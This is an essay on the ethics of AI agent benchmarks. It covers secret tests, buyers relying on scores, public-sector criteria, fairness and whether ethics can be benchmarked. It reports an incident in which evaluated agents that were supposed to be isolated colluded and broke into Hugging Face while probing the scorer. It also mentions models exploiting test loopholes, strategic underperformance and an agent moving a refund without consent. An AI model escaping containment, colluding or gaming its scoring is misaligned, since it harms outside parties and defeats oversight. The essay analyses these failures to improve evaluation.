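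Publishing everything would spoil many tests, because models could learn the solutions in training or look them up during a run. NIST therefore accepts that evaluators may withhold some tasks and share transcripts for a representative sample. In 2026 it also launched a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

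Keeping a benchmark secret makes its faults harder to find. Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-bench by reading its public issues and tests. A secret benchmark could have just as many faults, and a developer whose agent's correct answer was marked wrong would have no way to object.

An independent evaluator that hides its tasks from developers protects readers from inflated scores, but when a developer hides its own benchmark from everyone else, as OpenAI did with Expert-SWE, readers can't check a claim that the developer profits from. An evaluator with good reason for secrecy can still publish a sample, release old tasks when it replaces them, and let an independent auditor inspect the full set. A company could do the same with an internal test.

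### Acting on a score

Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team so that the model can handle incoming bug reports. The director doesn't know that the model may have seen some of the tasks in training. If the agent performs worse than expected, the engineers on that team, who didn't choose it, will have to fix its mistakes. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

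A buyer's duty to check depends on whom a mistake would harm and whether anyone can undo it. Someone choosing a coding assistant for a hobby project can reasonably rely on a leaderboard. An airline that lets an agent move customers' money should first try it on its own cases, with staff reviewing each action.

Developers usually want high scores, but if a high score brings heavier legal obligations, they have a reason to want a low one. A developer could get a low score without falsifying results by choosing a poor harness or a small budget. A regulator that took that score as proof of safety would expose the public to a risk it hadn't measured. Regulators should therefore ask for the best score the model can reach with a good harness and an adequate budget, preferably from an evaluator that doesn't work for the developer.

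Public offices have obligations that most companies don't. In Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, the researchers used theories of public administration and automation to work out what a benchmark would have to do to guide such an office. They then assessed existing benchmarks on five points:

- It tests meaningful tasks that depend on one another, as the steps of a real procedure do.
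- The tasks and data are realistic.
- The tasks occur in the public sector or fall under the same requirements.
- It reports what the agent costs to run.
- It reports some measure of fairness between groups of people.

To be realistic, the tasks together must also cover a whole procedure. Reviews of past failures, such as the Dutch benefits scandal and MIDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, often found too much emphasis on the decision itself and too little on the steps before and after it.

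The researchers searched an online archive and several conference collections for papers about language models, benchmarks and agents, and found 1,312. They labelled 54 by hand to develop and check their instructions, then had a language model label the rest. No benchmark met every criterion. Of the benchmarks classed as agentic, 20.7% reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness, and one reported both. Only eight process-based benchmarks dealt specifically with public-sector work, in areas such as courts, climate finance and logistics.

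Rystrøm and colleagues argue that labelling errors don't threaten the main result, because their language model generally labelled more papers as meeting the criteria than the human labellers did. Their figures show this for processes and realism but not for public-sector relevance, which the model found in 15.2% of papers and people found in 23.5%. The model could have missed some relevant benchmarks. The result probably still holds, because a complete benchmark would also have to report fairness. By the model's count, at most about 25 of the papers do, few enough for someone to read them all.

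The criteria describe an ideal benchmark, and the researchers deliberately ignored how hard it would be to build. They intend the list as a guide to how much an office can learn from a score, so a benchmark that meets three criteria is more useful than one that meets none. But an official who finds no fairness results should treat that as a limit on what the score supports, not as a sign that there is no problem.

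### Whose work and interests count

Averages can hide unfair treatment. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 benefit enquiries and answers 80% correctly. It could get 90% right for 800 people who write in the majority language and 40% right for the other 200. A designer who reports only the average has decided, perhaps without noticing, that this difference doesn't matter. Rystrøm and colleagues cite MAPS, which reports agents' results in 11 languages, as an example of how a benchmark can reveal such differences.

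The choice of tasks also favours some people. If a benchmark contains software repairs but no housing applications, developers learn how to improve their agents at the first and get no feedback on the second. Some tasks are objectionable in themselves. LaCroix and Luccioni describe image-editing research, accepted at leading conferences, in which models changed women's trousers into miniskirts. The women in the pictures might reasonably object even if a model did the task well.

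A benchmark's success rule determines whose wishes count in a task. Under tau-bench's main rule, the agent that moved James Taylor's refund without asking him got full marks. Requiring his consent would give weight to his interest in deciding where his money goes. Both rules involve a moral choice, so designers should explain their choice and consult the people affected, including passengers as well as airlines.

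These choices have wider effects once developers try to raise their scores on a benchmark. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning on software tasks, with rewards for passing tests. Training strengthens whatever passes, including habits that real users dislike. If the tests ignore long-winded code, a developer seeking a higher score has no reason to spend money making the code shorter. If asking a sensible question counts as failing, training will discourage questions. A model can also learn to exploit loopholes during training and then do the same during evaluation.

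LaCroix and Luccioni describe a similar effect on research as a whole. They point to a study of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers, 87% of which treated performance as a value. Benchmarks usually ignore efficiency, so researchers would rank a model that gains 0.5 points after a month of computing above one that gains 0.45 points after a week. This works against researchers in countries without large computing facilities and draws effort away from methods that need less computing.

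Steering a field isn't wrong in itself. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, credit shared test sets, including ImageNet for vision and a collection of problems for programs that prove theorems, with major advances in AI. A good test of benefit enquiries in 11 languages might lead developers to improve a service they would otherwise neglect. But whoever publishes a popular benchmark influences what other people work on, and should be ready to change the benchmark when it starts to reward the wrong thing.

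### Can a benchmark measure ethics?

Benchmarks leave out much that matters morally, but LaCroix and Luccioni argue that it is impossible to build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark needs a set of cases and a standard for marking the answers, and they think ethics can't supply the standard.

Some researchers have used moral dilemmas as test items. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, might approve of both interventions, while a follower of Kant would reject the second because it uses a person merely as a means. Philosophers designed these cases to expose such disagreements, so researchers who mark one answer as correct misunderstand what the cases are for.

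Researchers could instead use public opinion as the standard. In the Moral Machine experiment, website visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, for example its passengers or pedestrians. A car that matched the majority's choices would score well. But the answers record what people say a car should do, which may not be what it ought to do. LaCroix and Luccioni warn that a company could still advertise such a car as more ethical than a competitor's and gain unearned trust.

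In their third step, LaCroix and Luccioni object that people who build ethics benchmarks take a side on the nature of morality without defending it. Marking a moral answer right or wrong seems to assume *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Philosophers disagree about this view. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false, and emotivists hold that they express attitudes and so can't be true or false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't try to settle the dispute.

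In the 2025 version of their paper, LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a program might learn to recognise right actions even if there are no moral facts, just as it can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that the pictures are real and provide something to check against. Social conventions are real too, but a benchmark based on them would measure agreement with convention.

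Finally, they argue that a benchmark would fail even if there were moral facts, because the world contains endless rare situations that no test could cover. A program that mishandles one in chess might lose the game, but on the road it might kill somebody.

Other researchers accept much of the criticism but reject the conclusion. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that tested language models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference answer, and only 10 checked whether a judgement was reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues agree that reasonable people can disagree, so many questions have no single correct answer. They propose testing whether a model's judgements are reasonable and consistent, and how good its reasoning is. They also want models to pick out the morally important facts themselves. By their count, only one of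 the 69 papers gave models raw information without highlighting those facts.

Dennis and colleagues likewise suggest that a benchmark could accept a range of outcomes and assess the reasons a system gives. They think most people care less about dilemmas than about basic competence, such as whether a household robot will leave its current job to stop a child falling down the stairs. Similarly, according to UAB (the University of Alabama at Birmingham), a paper in *Nature* written partly by people at Google DeepMind explains why current tests don't prove moral competence and sets out how better ones might.

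These replies refute the claim that no useful moral test is possible. A designer who marks down a robot for ignoring the child needs only a standard that the people concerned can accept, not a theory of moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni could call this a test of values and ask whose values they are, which is a fair question for the designer to answer in print. Their argument from rare situations also applies to software tests, since no set of issues covers every fault. It shows that a good score can't guarantee good conduct everywhere, but not that the score is worthless. A developer could therefore defend the claim that its agent obtained consent in 97 of 100 cases that required it, but would mislead people by calling the agent "ethical" on that evidence.

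### People who never agreed to take part

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

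Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in whatever the agents' aim was, but the aim matters for preventing another one. METR's finding suggests that curiosity about the scoring can be enough to make an agent leave a test, even if the answers aren't outside it, so hiding the answers is no substitute for secure isolation. Some caution about motives is still sensible, because agents' written reasoning doesn't always reveal them.

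The Belmont Report of 1979, which underlies US rules on human-subjects research, calls for informed consent and a careful weighing of risks against benefits. METR's maintainer study fits these principles well because METR recruited the maintainers and they knew they were taking part.

Tests on live projects could easily fail to meet that standard. Suppose researchers had 20 models each submit patches for 50 open issues without asking the maintainers. If each patch took 15 minutes to review, volunteers would spend 250 hours on an experiment they hadn't agreed to join. An agent might also press them to accept its work. Researchers who want to study that behaviour can have another model play the maintainer, as tau-bench does with customers, or recruit consenting maintainers.

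Asking for consent could not have protected the staff and users of Hugging Face, because nobody could have known in advance whom to ask. The evaluators weren't studying them, so they weren't research subjects in the usual sense, and an ethics board that looked only for participants might have seen no issue. Evaluators therefore have to protect people outside the test by containing the agent. They should assume that it will try to get out, test the barriers before the run and watch for contact with outside systems during it. If a test needs internet access to be realistic, they should accept a less realistic test unless they can limit what the agent can reach.

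When containment fails, the people affected need to know quickly. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. For several days, Hugging Face investigated the intrusion without help from OpenAI, which had the agents' records. An evaluator that monitors its agents closely enough to stop a run could also warn their targets.

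An evaluator whose agents damage someone's systems should not only disclose the damage but also pay for the repairs and share the records needed to find every affected account. Clinical researchers have a similar duty to arrange treatment for participants they injure. Public reports such as METR's also help other evaluators avoid the same failure, and they can describe what went wrong without giving instructions for repeating it.

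### The case for shared tests

The best argument for keeping benchmarks despite these problems is that, without them, people would still make claims about agents. Developers would publish their most impressive demonstrations, customers would trade stories, and buyers would have no common basis for comparison. A small company with a good model would suffer most, because it couldn't use a public test to show that its model had beaten a famous rival's.

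Shared tests also let outsiders disprove a claim. Researchers could challenge Sakana's results because KernelBench is public and others could check what its grader had accepted. Nobody can do that with a polished video or a private benchmark such as Expert-SWE. Outsiders can also find and repair the faults in a shared test, which answers the complaint that benchmarks are too faulty to be worth having. Publishing a test partly answers the complaint that benchmarks become targets, since developers will aim at something and others can criticize a public target.

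A test is shared only if others can reproduce its conditions, so the argument for shared tests doesn't justify developers hiding their settings or human help. Rystrøm and colleagues' objection also stands, because hardly any benchmark reports fairness, and a public office can't compare agents on it however many people use the same tests. Nor does the argument justify what happened to Hugging Face, since evaluators can give every model the same tasks without letting any of them out of the test environment.
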